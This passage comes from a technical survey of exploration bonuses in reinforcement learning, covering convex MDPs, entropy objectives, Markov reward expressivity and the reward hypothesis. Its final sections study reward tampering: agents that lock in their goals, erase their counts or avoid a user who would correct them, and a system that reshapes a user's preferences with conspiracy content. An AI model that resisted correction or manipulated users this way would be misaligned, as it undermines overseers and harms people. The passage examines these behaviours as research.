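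Furutanpey and Dustdar tested the method on two small grid worlds, with 15 seeds each and no task reward in training. In a game of catching randomly moving butterflies, their agent averaged 3.47 catches per episode, against 2.29 for random walking and 3.26 for random network distillation, the method of Burda and colleagues. In a maze, its success rate at finding the exit, averaged over 20 episodes, peaked at 0.79, against 1.00 for random network distillation, which updates its bonus continuously. The two ablations switched off other components but kept the freeze, so the experiments do not show whether freezing helped.

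By the end of training, the agent's success rate in the maze had fallen to 0.04. Every method that trained on a bonus alone collapsed similarly, while an agent trained on the task reward still found the exit every time on 14 of 15 seeds. Furutanpey and Dustdar consider the collapse consistent with their result on vanishing novelty, since an agent that has thoroughly explored the maze has no further reason to go to the exit. They recommend keeping the policy from when the success rate peaked.

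## Proofs for rewards computed from the agent's own distribution of behaviour

A reward such as $-\ln q(s)$, where $q$ is a running model of how often the agent visits each state, need not fade as visits accumulate, so the proofs for fading bonuses don't cover it. The proofs that do cover it start from a fixed objective defined on occupancy and treat the changing reward as an intermediate quantity in an algorithm that optimises this objective.

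### Objectives that are functions of occupancy

Occupancy can cover actions as well as states, with $\rho_\pi(s,a)$ the share of time that policy $\pi$ spends taking action $a$ in state $s$. The average task reward is linear in $\rho_\pi$, but many other goals are not. A designer who wants broad exploration can maximise the entropy

$$H(\rho) = -\sum_{s,a} \rho(s,a)\ln\rho(s,a),$$

which is highest when the agent spreads its time evenly. One who wants the agent to imitate an expert can minimise the distance between the agent's occupancy and the expert's.

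*Reward is Enough for Convex MDPs* (Zahavy, Desjardins and colleagues, 2021) treats all of these as the problem of minimising a convex function $f(\rho)$ over the set of occupancies that some policy can produce. For exploration, $f$ is the negative entropy. The environment limits the set. In the three rooms in a row, an agent that moves at every step spends half its time in the middle room whatever it does. The most even split of time it can achieve is ¼, ½, ¼, with an entropy over rooms of 1.04, while a third in each room would give 1.10. The set is also convex, because an agent that picks one of two policies at random at the start of each episode has an occupancy halfway between theirs.

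If a small change in the policy shifts its occupancy by $\Delta$, the objective changes by about $\nabla f(\rho)\cdot\Delta$, so for small changes $-\nabla f(\rho)$ acts as a reward. With a linear objective, this vector is the same for every policy. With entropy, it is $-\ln\rho(s,a) - 1$, which changes whenever the policy does. The $-1$ makes no difference, because every policy collects it at every step. Barakat, Chakraborty and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Scalable General Utility Reinforcement Learning*, call such a vector a pseudo-reward.

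Dynamic programming over state values also stops working. How much a visit to one state adds to the entropy depends on how often the agent visits the others, so a state has no value of its own. Zhang, Koppel and colleagues (2020) conclude in *Variational Policy Gradient Method for Reinforcement Learning with General Utilities* that Q-learning and related methods cannot optimise these objectives directly.

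### A game between a policy and a cost

Zahavy and colleagues get ordinary reinforcement learning back by turning the problem into a game. They use the Fenchel conjugate of $f$, defined for a vector $c$ as

$$f^*(c) = \sup_y\,\left[c\cdot y - f(y)\right].$$

For each $c$, the linear function $c\cdot y - f^*(c)$ lies on or below $f$ everywhere, and $f^*(c)$ is the smallest amount to subtract for this to hold. If $f$ is convex and has no awkward jumps, the highest of these linear functions at any point equals $f$ there:

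$$f(\rho) = \max_c\,\left[c\cdot\rho - f^*(c)\right].$$

For the negative entropy, the conjugate is $f^*(c) = \sum_{s,a} e^{c(s,a)-1}$, and the maximising $c$ is $\ln\rho + 1$, which is the gradient of $f$. Minimising $f$ over occupancies is therefore the same as solving

$$\min_\rho\,\max_c\,\left[c\cdot\rho - f^*(c)\right].$$

One player chooses a policy, which determines the occupancy $\rho$. The other chooses a cost $c$ for each state-action pair. Once the cost is fixed, $f^*(c)$ is a constant, so the policy player faces an ordinary reinforcement learning problem with reward $-c$. In each of $K$ rounds, the cost player chooses $c_k$ based on the earlier occupancies, and the policy player then chooses a policy with occupancy $\rho_k$.

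The guarantee concerns the average, $\bar\rho_K = \frac{1}{K}\sum_k\rho_k$. Write $L(\rho,c)$ for the expression in brackets. A player's average regret is how much worse it did per round than the best single choice in hindsight. Suppose this is at most $\varepsilon_K$ for the policy player and $\delta_K$ for the cost player. Then

$$f(\bar\rho_K) = \max_c \frac1K\sum_k L(\rho_k,c) \;\le\; \frac1K\sum_k L(\rho_k,c_k) + \delta_K \;\le\; \min_\rho\frac1K\sum_k L(\rho,c_k) + \varepsilon_K + \delta_K \;\le\; f_{\min} + \varepsilon_K + \delta_K.$$

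The first step holds because $L$ is linear in $\rho$, so the average payoff of the occupancies is the payoff of the average occupancy. The next two apply the regret bounds. The last holds because $L(\rho,c_k)$ never exceeds $f(\rho)$. Zahavy and colleagues give algorithms for both players whose average regret shrinks like $1/\sqrt K$, and so

$$f(\bar\rho_K) - f_{\min} \le O(1/\sqrt K).$$

Halving the guaranteed error takes four times as many rounds. The averaged policy has exactly the occupancy $\bar\rho_K$, so the bound applies to it. The argument does not bound the error of any single $\rho_k$, including the last.

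The bound also implies that runs with different seeds approach the same average occupancy, because entropy is strictly concave and so only one occupancy maximises it. Their final policies may still behave quite differently.

These rates assume bounded rewards, so they don't cover raw entropy, where $-\ln\rho$ grows without limit as $\rho$ approaches zero. A common fix is to add a small constant inside the logarithm. *Global Optimality for Constrained Exploration via Penalty Regularization* (Wolf, Fatkhullin and He, 2026) analyses $-\sum\rho\ln(\rho+\sigma)$. With $\sigma = 0.01$, a pair that the agent never visits has a reward of 4.6 instead of infinity.

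The policy player doesn't have to solve each round's problem completely. Zahavy and colleagues prove that UCRL2, an algorithm that plans with the most favourable model consistent with its data, keeps its regret low even when the reward changes every round, provided it receives the current reward. With UCRL2 as the policy player, their method needs on the order of $1/\varepsilon^2$ samples to come within $\varepsilon$ of the optimum, compared with $1/\varepsilon^3$ for their version that nearly solves each round. Both counts leave out the samples needed to estimate the agent's occupancy, which the cost player uses. If fresh samples are drawn for every policy, the total goes back up to $1/\varepsilon^3$.

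### Frank–Wolfe in two rooms

The best-known algorithm of this kind, from *Provably Efficient Maximum Entropy Exploration* (Hazan, Kakade and colleagues, 2019), predates the game formulation. It uses the Frank–Wolfe method, a standard way of minimising a convex function over a convex set. Zahavy and colleagues show that it corresponds to a particular choice of players in the game. The cost player sets $c_k = \nabla f(\bar\rho_{k-1})$, the gradient at the average of all past occupancies, and the policy player finds an optimal policy for the reward $-c_k$. The algorithm adds that policy to the mixture, recomputes the gradient and repeats.

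Suppose a left room and a right room open off a hall. In each round, the agent enters one room and returns to the hall. The reward is $-\ln q$, where $q$ is the room's share of all room visits so far. The agent starts with the left room and goes left when the rewards tie.

| Visits so far | Reward, left | Reward, right | Next visit |
|---|---|---|---|
| left | 0 | infinite | right |
| left, right | 0.693 | 0.693 | left (tie) |
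| left, right, left | 0.405 | 1.099 | right |
| left, right, left, right | 0.693 | 0.693 | left (tie) |
| left, right, left, right, left | 0.511 | 0.916 | right |

After three visits, two of them to the left room, the left room's reward is $-\ln(2/3) = 0.405$ and the right room's is $-\ln(1/3) = 1.099$, so the next policy goes right. Each room's share of the visits approaches one half. The entropy of the mixture is 0.637 after three visits and 0.673 after five, and the maximum is $\ln 2 = 0.693$. After an odd number $K$ of visits, the entropy is below the maximum by about $1/(2K^2)$, much less than the general bound allows.

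But each policy in the sequence always enters just one room, so each has an entropy of zero. An engineer who keeps only the last policy, as is usual, gets an agent that never enters the other room. The rewards for the two rooms both approach 0.693, but the policies never settle, because any difference in reward makes one room strictly better.

### No fixed reward singles out the even split

A designer cannot always find the right reward in advance and train on it from the start. Zahavy and colleagues prove (Lemma 1) that for some environments and some convex objectives, no fixed reward has the same set of optimal policies as the objective.

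The two rooms are enough to prove it. Let the fixed rewards be $r_L$ and $r_R$, and let the agent go left with probability $p$. Its average reward per visit is

$$p\,r_L + (1-p)\,r_R.$$

If $r_L > r_R$, only $p = 1$ is optimal, and if $r_L < r_R$, only $p = 0$ is. If $r_L = r_R$, every value of $p$ is optimal. The even split, $p = 1/2$, is the only policy that maximizes entropy, but no choice of $r_L$ and $r_R$ makes it the only optimal policy.

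The reward on which the algorithm converges, 0.693 for both rooms, is therefore useless for training a new agent. The same problem arises in larger environments, because if a randomised policy is optimal for some fixed reward, so is every deterministic policy that uses only actions the randomised one sometimes takes. Markov rewards cannot express this goal because the best policy has to be random.

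### State marginal matching

Lee and colleagues generalise the entropy objective by letting the designer choose a target distribution $p^*$ over states. The agent minimises the Kullback–Leibler divergence from its own distribution to the target, which is the same as maximising

$$\mathbb{E}_{s\sim\rho_\pi}\left[\ln p^*(s) - \ln\rho_\pi(s)\right].$$

The reward is positive for states the agent visits less often than the target requires and negative for states it visits too often. With a uniform target, this is entropy maximisation.

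Lee and colleagues replace the unknown $\rho_\pi$ with a density model $q$, which gives another two-player game, between a policy and a density model. They solve it by fictitious play, in which each player responds to the average of the other's past strategies. In practice the agent stores the states visited by all its policies, fits $q$ to them, and trains the next policy on the reward $\ln p^*(s) - \ln q(s)$. With a uniform target and an exact density model, this is the same process as in the two-room example.

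Fitting $q$ to the whole history matters most when the target is uneven. Suppose the target is 90% left and 10% right. If $q$ describes only the latest policy and gives every room at least 1%, then after a policy that goes left, the left room's reward is $\ln(0.9/0.99) = -0.10$ and the right room's is $\ln(0.1/0.01) = 2.30$. The next policy therefore goes right, and the policies keep alternating, so each room gets half the visits. If $q$ describes all past visits, the agent goes right only when the left room has had more than 90% of them, and the shares of visits approach the target.

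As Cloud, Wang and Kerr (2022) explain in *Anticipatory Fictitious Play*, the average strategies in fictitious play converge to an equilibrium only in the limit, and possibly slowly. Lee and colleagues state that fictitious play reaches an equilibrium in finite time, which is stronger than the theorem they rely on, proved by Julia Robinson in 1951. In rock-paper-scissors, the average strategies spiral in towards the equilibrium, and with ties broken at random the error shrinks no faster than $1/\sqrt t$ after $t$ rounds. Robinson's theorem also covers only games with finitely many moves, whereas a density model can take infinitely many values. The bound of Zahavy and colleagues fits state marginal matching better, as long as the rewards are bounded, and they list the method among their examples.

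### Why other bonuses may leave no exploring policy

Lee and colleagues also argue that prediction-error and count bonuses cannot produce a single policy that explores, even without a task reward. In a deterministic environment, a fully trained predictor makes no errors, so its bonus is zero everywhere. A count bonus likewise tends to zero once the agent has visited every state many times. Either bonus then stops influencing the policy.

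Prediction errors may persist in a stochastic environment. For this case, Lee and colleagues consider an algorithm that alternates between computing a bonus and finding an optimal policy for it. Finding each policy means solving an ordinary MDP, which always has a deterministic solution, so they conclude that the algorithm cannot settle on an exploring policy.

The argument holds in environments like the two rooms, where covering everything requires different choices in the same state, but it does not hold in every environment. A count bonus need not vanish everywhere, as with the neglected arm of the slot machine, and a deterministic policy sometimes explores well. In a ring of rooms, for example, an agent that always walks clockwise visits every room equally often.

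Lee and colleagues use the same reasoning to explain why these bonuses still work well on single tasks. Together, the policies from a training run visit a wide range of states, and the agent's stored data come from all of these policies. An agent that only needs varied data to learn a task does not need its final policy to explore.

### Experiments with state marginal matching

Lee and colleagues tested this in a small grid world with two hallways, where they could compute every model and optimal policy exactly. In most cells, the agent's chosen move took effect only 10% of the time, and otherwise the environment moved it at random. They placed a "noisy TV" cell with adjustable randomness where the hallways crossed.

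State marginal matching spread its visits evenly over the grid. Agents trained with count bonuses, either of two prediction-error bonuses, or a reward for random actions all favoured the noisy cell. As Lee and colleagues made that cell more random, the entropy of state visits fell for the prediction-error method that uses an inverse model but stayed high for state marginal matching. When they removed the historical averaging, the policy and the density model kept shifting between the left and right halves of the grid, each in response to the other, much as in the two rooms.

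Lee and colleagues then tested state marginal matching on a simulated robotics task with a gripper arm and a block. After a million steps, it reached at least as high a state entropy as the other methods. They concede that this comparison is somewhat unfair, because their method maximises entropy.

The other robot was the D'Claw, a three-fingered hand that turns a knob. Lee and colleagues trained policies in simulation, ran them on the physical hand, and averaged each of 5 training runs over 100 evaluation episodes. State marginal matching turned the knob more, and further in both directions, than soft actor-critic, a standard algorithm that rewards random actions. One-sided t-tests gave p = 0.046 for the number of rotations, 0.019 for the largest clockwise angle and 0.001 for the largest anticlockwise angle. A standard correction for running three tests would lower the threshold from 0.05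 to about 0.017, and only the last result would pass. The tests compare the method only with soft actor-critic, not with the count and curiosity bonuses. In another experiment, both algorithms learned directly on the hand for 100,000 steps, about nine hours, and state marginal matching again covered a wider range of angles.

The most direct evidence on historical averaging comes from a search task in the block simulation, where agents had to find an unknown goal using exploration they had already learned. State marginal matching needed a quarter as many episodes as the curiosity bonus of Pathak and colleagues to reach the same success rate. Without historical averaging, it did about as well as the curiosity bonus. Training several policies at once, each with its own density model, also helped, though less so when the agent already used averaging. The size of these effects is uncertain because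 there were only four seeds, but the results suggest that averaging matters more than the choice between a density model and a prediction error.

### Getting the last policy to converge

The policies in the two rooms keep switching because each one is fully optimized for the latest reward. An agent that changes its policy a little at a time can converge instead. Suppose it goes left with probability $p$ and follows the slope of the entropy, $\ln\frac{1-p}{p}$, with a step size of 0.1. Starting from $p = 0.667$, it moves to 0.597, 0.558 and 0.535, and continues towards one half. The reward still changes at every step, but the successive policies converge. With a step size above 0.5, the agent would overshoot and not converge.

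Zhang and colleagues proved in 2020 that this works in general for concave objectives. The difficulty is that the objective is concave in the occupancy but usually not in the policy, so gradient ascent might stop at a poor local optimum. They show that it doesn't if policies and occupancies correspond one to one and a small change in occupancy requires only a small change in the policy's parameters. From the current policy, one can always move a fraction $\alpha$ of the way towards the optimal occupancy. Concavity ensures that this closes at least a fraction $\alpha$ of the gap to the optimum, and a gradient step does at least as well, apart from an error due to curvature:

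$$\text{gap}_{k+1} \le (1-\alpha)\,\text{gap}_k + C\alpha^2.$$

The constant $C$ depends on the smoothness of the objective and the size of the set of occupancies. Choosing $\alpha$ well at each step makes the gap shrink like $1/k$, and exponentially fast if the objective is strongly concave. The theorem assumes exact gradients. For policies stored as tables, it also requires that episodes can start in any state.

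So whether the last policy converges depends on the method, not the objective. In their grid world, Lee and colleagues computed an exact optimal policy for each reward, which makes oscillation most likely. Deep reinforcement learning usually changes the policy gradually, but it seldom meets the theorem's conditions.

Later work replaces exact gradients with sampled ones. Barakat and colleagues fit a density model to each policy's visits, compute the pseudo-reward from the model, and take one policy-gradient step. They prove that the last policy comes within $\varepsilon$ of the optimum after on the order of $m/\varepsilon^4$ samples, where $m$ is the number of parameters in the density model. The number of states does not appear in the bound, but the density model has to be accurate for every policy produced during training. The proof also assumes the close correspondence between policies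 and occupancies, which they call a strong assumption. It holds for tabular policies but is hard to establish for neural networks.

Wolf and colleagues prove a similar result for an agent that must explore under a constraint, such as a limit on time spent in dangerous states. They point out that a guarantee on averages is especially weak here. If half the policies exceed the limit and the other half stay below it by the same amount, the average meets the limit, yet half the policies are unsafe. Averaging the weights of several networks also makes little sense, and an agent that instead draws one of its past policies at random has to store them all.

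Their method subtracts a penalty proportional to the square of any constraint violation from the entropy and follows the gradient of the result. In finite environments, the last policy comes within $\varepsilon$ of the best entropy and within $\varepsilon$ of satisfying the constraint, both on average over the randomness of training. This takes about $1/\varepsilon^6$ trajectories, or a million for $\varepsilon = 0.1$, ignoring constant and logarithmic factors. They expect the true number to be lower. In a grid world with 10 seeds, 92% of the policies from the last 1,000 training epochs exceeded the limit by no more than 0.01, compared with 51% for an earlier method that adjusts the weight of a penalty on violations during training. The earlier method's policies oscillated around the limit.

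In *Maximum Entropy Exploration Without the Rollouts*, Kulkarni (2026) computes a high-entropy policy without repeatedly running the agent to estimate how often it visits each state. Each iteration raises the entropy of the long-run distribution, and the entropy converges. The experiments cover deterministic grid worlds. In *Last-Iterate Guarantees for Online Reinforcement Learning in Structured Constrained MDPs*, Tran, Huynh and colleagues (2026) prove guarantees for the last policy in constrained problems, without storing past policies. In their synthetic test, the method was stable with a regularising term and oscillated more without it.

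### One episode and the average of many

All these guarantees describe occupancy averaged over infinitely many episodes. With an ordinary reward this is harmless, because the expected return of one episode equals the long-run average. *Challenging Common Assumptions in Convex Reinforcement Learning* (Mutti, De Santi and colleagues, 2022) shows that this equivalence fails for nonlinear objectives. For example, the average entropy of single episodes is never above the entropy of the average occupancy and can be well below it.

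With episodes of two visits in the two-room example, three agents can have the same average occupancy and behave quite differently within an episode:

| Behaviour | Entropy of the average occupancy | Average entropy of one episode |
|---|---|---|
| Pick a room at random and visit it twice | 0.693 | 0 |
| Pick a room at random before each visit | 0.693 | 0.347 |
| Pick a room at random, then visit the other | 0.693 | 0.693 |

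The first row is the averaged policy that the Frank–Wolfe method produces. It is optimal by the usual measure, yet the agent visits only one room in each episode. The second row is the policy that gradient ascent approaches, which is the best policy for an agent without memory. The third requires the agent to remember which room it has visited.

Mutti and colleagues bound the loss from optimising the long-run objective when the agent will run for only $n$ episodes. With probability at least $1-\delta$, the loss is at most

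$$4LT\sqrt{\frac{2S\ln(4T/\delta)}{n}},$$

where $T$ is the episode length, $S$ the number of states and $L$ a limit on how fast the objective can change. The loss disappears as $n$ grows, but for small $n$ the formula says little. With three states, six steps, one episode, $\delta = 0.05$ and $L = 1$, it gives 146, although entropy over three states cannot exceed 1.10.

The experiments show more directly that this loss can occur. In a three-state environment with six-step episodes, the best policy for a single episode was deterministic, used memory, and visited the states equally often in all 1,000 runs. The best policy for the long-run objective chose actions at random in all three states, and its visits were uneven in some episodes. Similarly, in an imitation task with 12-step episodes, only the policy with memory matched the expert's proportions exactly every time.

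To find the best single-episode policy, Mutti and colleagues treat the entire history of the episode as the state. The only reward is $F(d)$, which the agent receives at the end, where $F$ is the objective and $d$ the proportions of visits to each state in that episode. This is an ordinary MDP with a fixed reward, so it has a deterministic optimal policy, but the number of histories grows exponentially with the length of the episode. For entropy, the agent needs much less memory, because the final reward depends only on how often it visited each state. Six visits to three states can occur in 729 orders but give only 28 different sets of counts. The agent therefore needs to observe only its current state and its visit counts, which is the augmented state again, with counts that reset every episode. *Solving General-Utility Markov Decision Processes in the Single-Trial Regime with Online Planning*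 (2025) addresses the same single-episode problem by planning during the episode.

### Whether entropy is the right objective

An explicit objective makes it easier to ask whether the agent does what the designer wanted. Entropy directly expresses the goal of even coverage, but it can fail if the designer wanted the agent to learn about its environment. Viteri and colleagues construct a three-state environment in which one opening action reveals an unknown fact about how the environment works. Every policy that maximises the entropy of state visits instead goes to a random state, which reveals nothing, and stays there. This randomness spreads the agent's visits across runs, whereas the unknown fact is the same in every run of a given world and adds no spread.

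The convergence theory also does not cover the related reward used by DIAYN, a method that trains a set of different behaviours, or "skills", and rewards each skill for visiting states that identify it. Zahavy and colleagues show that DIAYN maximises the same underlying convex objective that GAIL, an imitation method, minimises. Only the minimisation is a convex problem, so the $1/\sqrt K$ guarantee does not extend to DIAYN. Even finding DIAYN's exact optimum would not ensure informative exploration. In a five-state environment from Viteri and colleagues, every optimal set of skills takes the informative action at most half the time.

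## When a fixed goal can describe an agent with a changing reward

A reward can keep changing while the goal behind it stays the same. In the two rooms off a hall, the reward for each room rose and fell throughout training, but the objective was always to maximise entropy. Whether a fixed goal describes the agent itself is harder to say, partly because people can mean four different things by it:

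1. Some reward makes the agent's policy optimal.
2. Some Markov reward makes that policy optimal and rules out the alternatives.
3. Some fixed utility over whole histories does the same. A history is the full record of what the agent observed and did, and a utility gives each history a number.
4. The agent plans for such a utility, by predicting where its actions lead and choosing those that score best.

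The first claim is always true, because a reward of zero everywhere makes every policy optimal. *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (Abel, Dabney and colleagues, 2021) excludes this solution by requiring a minimum gap in value between policies that should rank differently.

The second claim is nearly as easy to satisfy if the policy is deterministic and has no memory. The reward can be 1 whenever the agent takes the action the policy would take, and 0 otherwise. A policy then earns the maximum only if it makes the same choices as the original in every state it reaches. But this reward only restates the policy, so statistical tests for goals have to rule it out. If someone rearranged the doors between the rooms, the agent would still be rewarded for its old moves.

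A reward explains more if it also accounts for what the agent does in other environments, but this is a stricter test. Abel and colleagues prove that a task can have a suitable Markov reward in each of several environments even though no single reward suits them all.

### Behaviour that no Markov reward picks out

The second claim fails for policies that must be random, such as the even split between two rooms, and for policies that need memory. It can also fail for a set of policies, even when each policy in the set is deterministic and has no memory.

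Abel and colleagues consider a designer who accepts any policy in some set, or who ranks policies or trajectories. For each kind of task, they find an environment in which no Markov reward expresses some task of that kind. Their main example has two states and two actions, and the designer accepts any policy that uses each action in exactly one state. If both such policies are optimal, then both actions are optimal in both states, so the policies that use the same action in both states are also optimal. In another example, the agent may move in any direction on a grid as long as it always moves in the same one.

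Sets of policies matter here because different seeds can produce different policies. Suppose three rooms form a ring, and a count bonus trains the agent to walk clockwise with some seeds and anticlockwise with others. Let $S$ be the sum of any fixed rewards assigned to the six possible moves. Each circuit uses three moves, and the two circuits together use all six, so their average reward per step is $S/6$. The agent could also shuttle between two neighbouring rooms. The three possible shuttles use two moves each and together use all six, so their average is also $S/6$. At least one shuttle must therefore earn as much per step as the lower-earning circuit, so any fixed reward that accepts both circuits also accepts a policy that never visits one of the rooms. This means no fixed reward accepts exactly the set of policies that training produces, even though each policy in the set has a fixed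 reward that picks it out.

A computer can efficiently check whether a suitable reward exists. Abel and colleagues' algorithm calculates how often each acceptable policy visits each state, and does the same for its unacceptable neighbours, the policies that differ from it in a single state. It then uses linear programming to look for a reward under which the acceptable policies perform equally well and these neighbours do worse. Checking the neighbours is enough because any policy can be improved one state at a time until it is optimal, and a path from an unacceptable policy to an acceptable one has to pass through a neighbour. In small random environments, the researchers found that some tasks were inexpressible under nearly all the settings they tried. The share of expressible tasks fell as the acceptable policies became less alike.

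*On the Expressivity of Multidimensional Markov Reward* (2023) shows that a reward with several components can characterise any set of deterministic policies, but goals expressed this way violate at least one of the conditions under which a single-number reward is enough.

### The axioms behind the reward hypothesis

Those conditions come from Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2022), in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*. The reward hypothesis, due to Richard Sutton, is that every goal amounts to maximising the expected sum of a single number that the agent receives. Bowling and colleagues represent a goal as a set of preferences over histories and over lotteries between histories. They prove that a Markov reward can express the preferences exactly when five axioms hold:

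1. Completeness. Given any two lotteries, the designer prefers one or is indifferent.
2. Transitivity. Preferences never run in a circle.
3. Independence. If the designer prefers A to B, then a coin flip between A and C is better than the same coin flip between B and C. If A and B are equally good, so are the two coin flips.
4. Continuity. If B ranks between A and C, some lottery between A and C is exactly as good as B.
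5. Temporal γ-indifference. Putting the same transition $t$ in front of two histories multiplies the difference in their worth by a factor $\gamma(t)$ between 0 and 1, which depends only on $t$.

The first four are the standard axioms of expected utility. They guarantee a utility $u$ whose expected value ranks the lotteries. With the fifth, the utility splits into steps:

$$u(t\cdot h) = r(t) + \gamma(t)\,u(h),$$

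where $t\cdot h$ is the history $h$ with $t$ in front. Because the discount can vary from one transition to another, the theorem covers discounted, episodic and average-reward problems.

A count bonus fails the fifth axiom. In the earlier example of the left and right rooms, suppose each visit is one transition and the utility is the total bonus, with $1/\sqrt{n}$ for the $n$-th visit to a room. A single visit to either room is worth 1. If a visit to the left room is added before each, "left, left" is worth 1.707 and "left, right" is worth 2. The difference in utility has gone from 0 to 0.293, and multiplying 0 by any factor still gives 0.

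Including the count in the transition fixes the problem. The first and second visits to the left room are then different transitions, with fixed rewards of 1 and 0.707, and the total is an ordinary sum. Bowling and colleagues suggest the same fix for an agent that receives 0 or 1 at random, then chooses 0 or 1 itself, and is penalized for variance in the total. If the penalty is large enough, the agent should choose the opposite of what it received, which it can do only if it remembers what that was.

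The entropy of average occupancy violates a different axiom, independence, and memory doesn't help. A run spent entirely in the left room and a run spent entirely in the right room both have zero entropy, so the designer is indifferent between them. By independence, the designer should also be indifferent between the right-room run and a coin flip between the two runs. But the coin flip has an average occupancy of one half in each room, which gives an entropy of 0.693, so the designer prefers it. No utility over single histories can produce this ranking, because the two runs would have equal utility and the coin flip's expected utility is their average. The single-episode entropy of Mutti and colleagues avoids the problem by scoring each episode separately.

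Constraints cause similar problems. Bowling and colleagues show that a goal with a limit on the average of some quantity can violate both independence and continuity, because mixing a history that exceeds the limit with one below it can bring the average within the limit.

*Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (2024) points out that the hypothesis excludes goals that the designer cannot compare or cannot measure on a common scale. Anyone who adds a bonus to a task reward has already accepted a common scale, because the weight $\beta$ sets how much task reward a unit of novelty is worth.

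### A lifetime of bonuses as one fixed utility

If $N_h(s)$ is the number of counted visits to state $s$ in history $h$, the total count bonus is

$$U(h) = \sum_s \sum_{n=1}^{N_h(s)} \frac{1}{\sqrt n}.$$

Nothing in this formula changes during training. Bowling and colleagues point out that any utility over histories can be paid out step by step, by giving the agent the difference that each new transition makes:

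$$r(t;h) = u(h\cdot t) - u(h).$$

For $U$, this difference is $1/\sqrt N$, where $N$ is the updated count, so it equals the count bonus. The changing reward is therefore the change in a fixed utility at each step. Discounting gives later rewards less weight, but the total is still a fixed function of the history. Once the state includes the counts, the reward is Markov, so a fixed goal exists on the augmented state.

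This fixed goal describes the reward, but the agent may not be pursuing it. Lidayan, Dennis and Russell (2024), in *BAMDP Shaping*, extend the augmented state to the learner's whole history. With this state, a learning algorithm is itself a policy that maps histories to actions. Everitt, Filan and colleagues (2016), in *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents*, make the same observation about Q-learning and SARSA, a related algorithm. Each follows one policy from start to finish, even though the action it would take in a given state keeps changing.

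Everitt, Filan and colleagues also note that every deterministic policy over histories is optimal for some utility, such as one that rewards the agent for doing what the policy would do. A whole training run with a fixed seed is such a policy, so the third claim is as easy to satisfy as the second. The more interesting question is whether the learner maximises $U$ in particular. Lidayan and colleagues explain that the best policy over histories has to plan for how its future knowledge will change its future choices. An agent doing this for a count bonus would have to foresee the bonus shrinking.

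### Five visits to a new room

Suppose an agent has five steps left and can spend them in a room it has never visited. If it treats the current bonus of 1 as permanent, it expects a total of 5. If it foresees the decline, it expects

$$1 + 0.71 + 0.58 + 0.50 + 0.45 = 3.23.$$

The two agents may still behave alike. Suppose a workroom next door gives a fixed task reward of 0.8 per step, and either agent can switch rooms freely. The agent that treats the bonus as permanent plans to stay in the new room for all five steps. But after one visit the bonus drops to 0.71, so the agent moves to the workroom for the other four steps. Its total reward is $1 + 4 \times 0.8 = 4.2$, which is also the most that the agent with foresight can get.

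They differ when undoing a choice means losing reward. Suppose the agent can start in either room, but switching later takes a step that gives no reward.

| Steps left | Current bonus | Value of staying if the bonus were permanent | True value of staying | Value of the workroom |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1.00 | 5.00 | 3.23 | 4.00 |
| 4 | 0.71 | 2.83 | 2.23 | 2.40 |
| 3 | 0.58 | 1.73 | 1.52 | 1.60 |
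| 2 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.95 | 0.80 |
| 1 | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0 |

The first row compares starting in the new room with starting in the workroom, and the other rows account for the step lost by leaving the new room. An agent that treats the bonus as permanent compares the third column with the fifth. It starts in the new room, stays there, and earns 3.23. An agent with foresight compares the fourth column with the fifth, starts in the workroom, and earns 4. With four or three steps left, leaving would still be worth the lost step, but the first agent overestimates the bonus by just enough to stay.

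### Considering or ignoring changes to the reward

Everitt, Hutter and colleagues (2019) draw a related distinction in *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* for agents whose reward function can change while they act. If $\Theta_t$ is the reward function's settings at time $t$, a standard agent maximises the sum of $R(S_t;\Theta_t)$, scoring each future state by the reward function in force when it gets there. They also analyse an alternative that Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed in 2007, in which the agent at time $k$ maximises the sum of $R(S_t;\Theta_k)$, scoring all future states by its current reward function.

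An agent of this second type can either consider the change, predicting that its later actions will serve later reward functions, or ignore it, planning as if its later actions will still serve the current one.

The agent that expects 3.23 is a standard agent with an accurate forecast. The agent that expects 5 scores the future by its current reward function, but we can't tell from that figure alone whether it considers or ignores the change. A lock can distinguish all three kinds of agent. The agent can again move freely between the new room and the workroom, but before it starts, it can choose to lock itself into the new room for all five steps.

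| How the agent evaluates its options | Locked in | Free to move | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scores each visit by the bonus at the time | 3.23 | 4.20 | Stays free |
| Scores by the current bonus, ignores the change | 5.00 | 5.00 | Indifferent |
| Scores by the current bonus, considers the change | 5.00 | 4.20 | Locks itself in |

The agent in the last row predicts that it will lose interest in the new room after one visit. That is a loss of 0.8 under its current reward, so it uses the lock to keep its later self from leaving.

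If the agent could instead erase its visit counts without losing any reward, the standard agent would do so after every visit and collect the full bonus of 1 each time. The agent that considers the change would also erase them, so that its later self stays in the new room. Only the agent that ignores the change has no reason to interfere. Everitt, Filan and colleagues prove similar results for agents that can rewrite their own utility functions. Agents that judge the future by their future utility function benefit from switching to a function that is always satisfied. Agents that use their current utility function and foresee the effects of a rewrite avoid harmful changes, but they also resist corrections and may change themselves so that they no longer explore.

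Everitt, Hutter and colleagues illustrate the difference with a grid world where the agent should collect diamonds. Its reward function mistakenly rewards collecting rocks at first, but a user corrects this if the agent walks past. The agent can also step on tiles that change the rewards for rocks and diamonds. The standard agent makes both rewarding and collects everything. The agent that takes changes to its reward function into account avoids the user and collects rocks. The agent that ignores such changes lets the user correct the reward function and collects diamonds, as intended. They conclude that the better design depends on whether it matters more to protect the reward function from accidents or to let the user change it. With a count bonus, the designer wants the reward to change, which favours an agent that doesn't resist the change.

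Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, examine the same choice when the reward represents a person's preferences and an AI system can alter them. In one example, a system can show conspiracy content to a user, Bob. He initially rates this at −100, but seeing it turns him into a conspiracy theorist, who rates further exposure at +100. If the system scores each step by Bob's preferences at the time, its best policy over more than two steps is to keep showing him the content. If it scores every step by his initial preferences, it never shows it. Both rules are fixed utilities over histories. Carroll and colleagues stress that adding Bob's preferences to the state doesn't settle which rule is right. The count bonus leaves the same choice open, though less is at stake. The first rule gives 3.23 and the second gives 5.

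### How ordinary algorithms treat the decline

The value equation in MBIE-EB, Strehl and Littman's algorithm, applies the current bonus to every future visit, so the algorithm plans as if that bonus were permanent. With $\beta = 1$ and $\gamma = 0.9$, it values an action with a bonus of 1 that leads back to the same state at 10 in bonuses, but the bonuses the agent would actually collect by repeating the action are worth about 4.5. This is not a flaw in MBIE-EB, because the bonus serves only as an error bar and the agent isn't meant to maximise its lifetime total.

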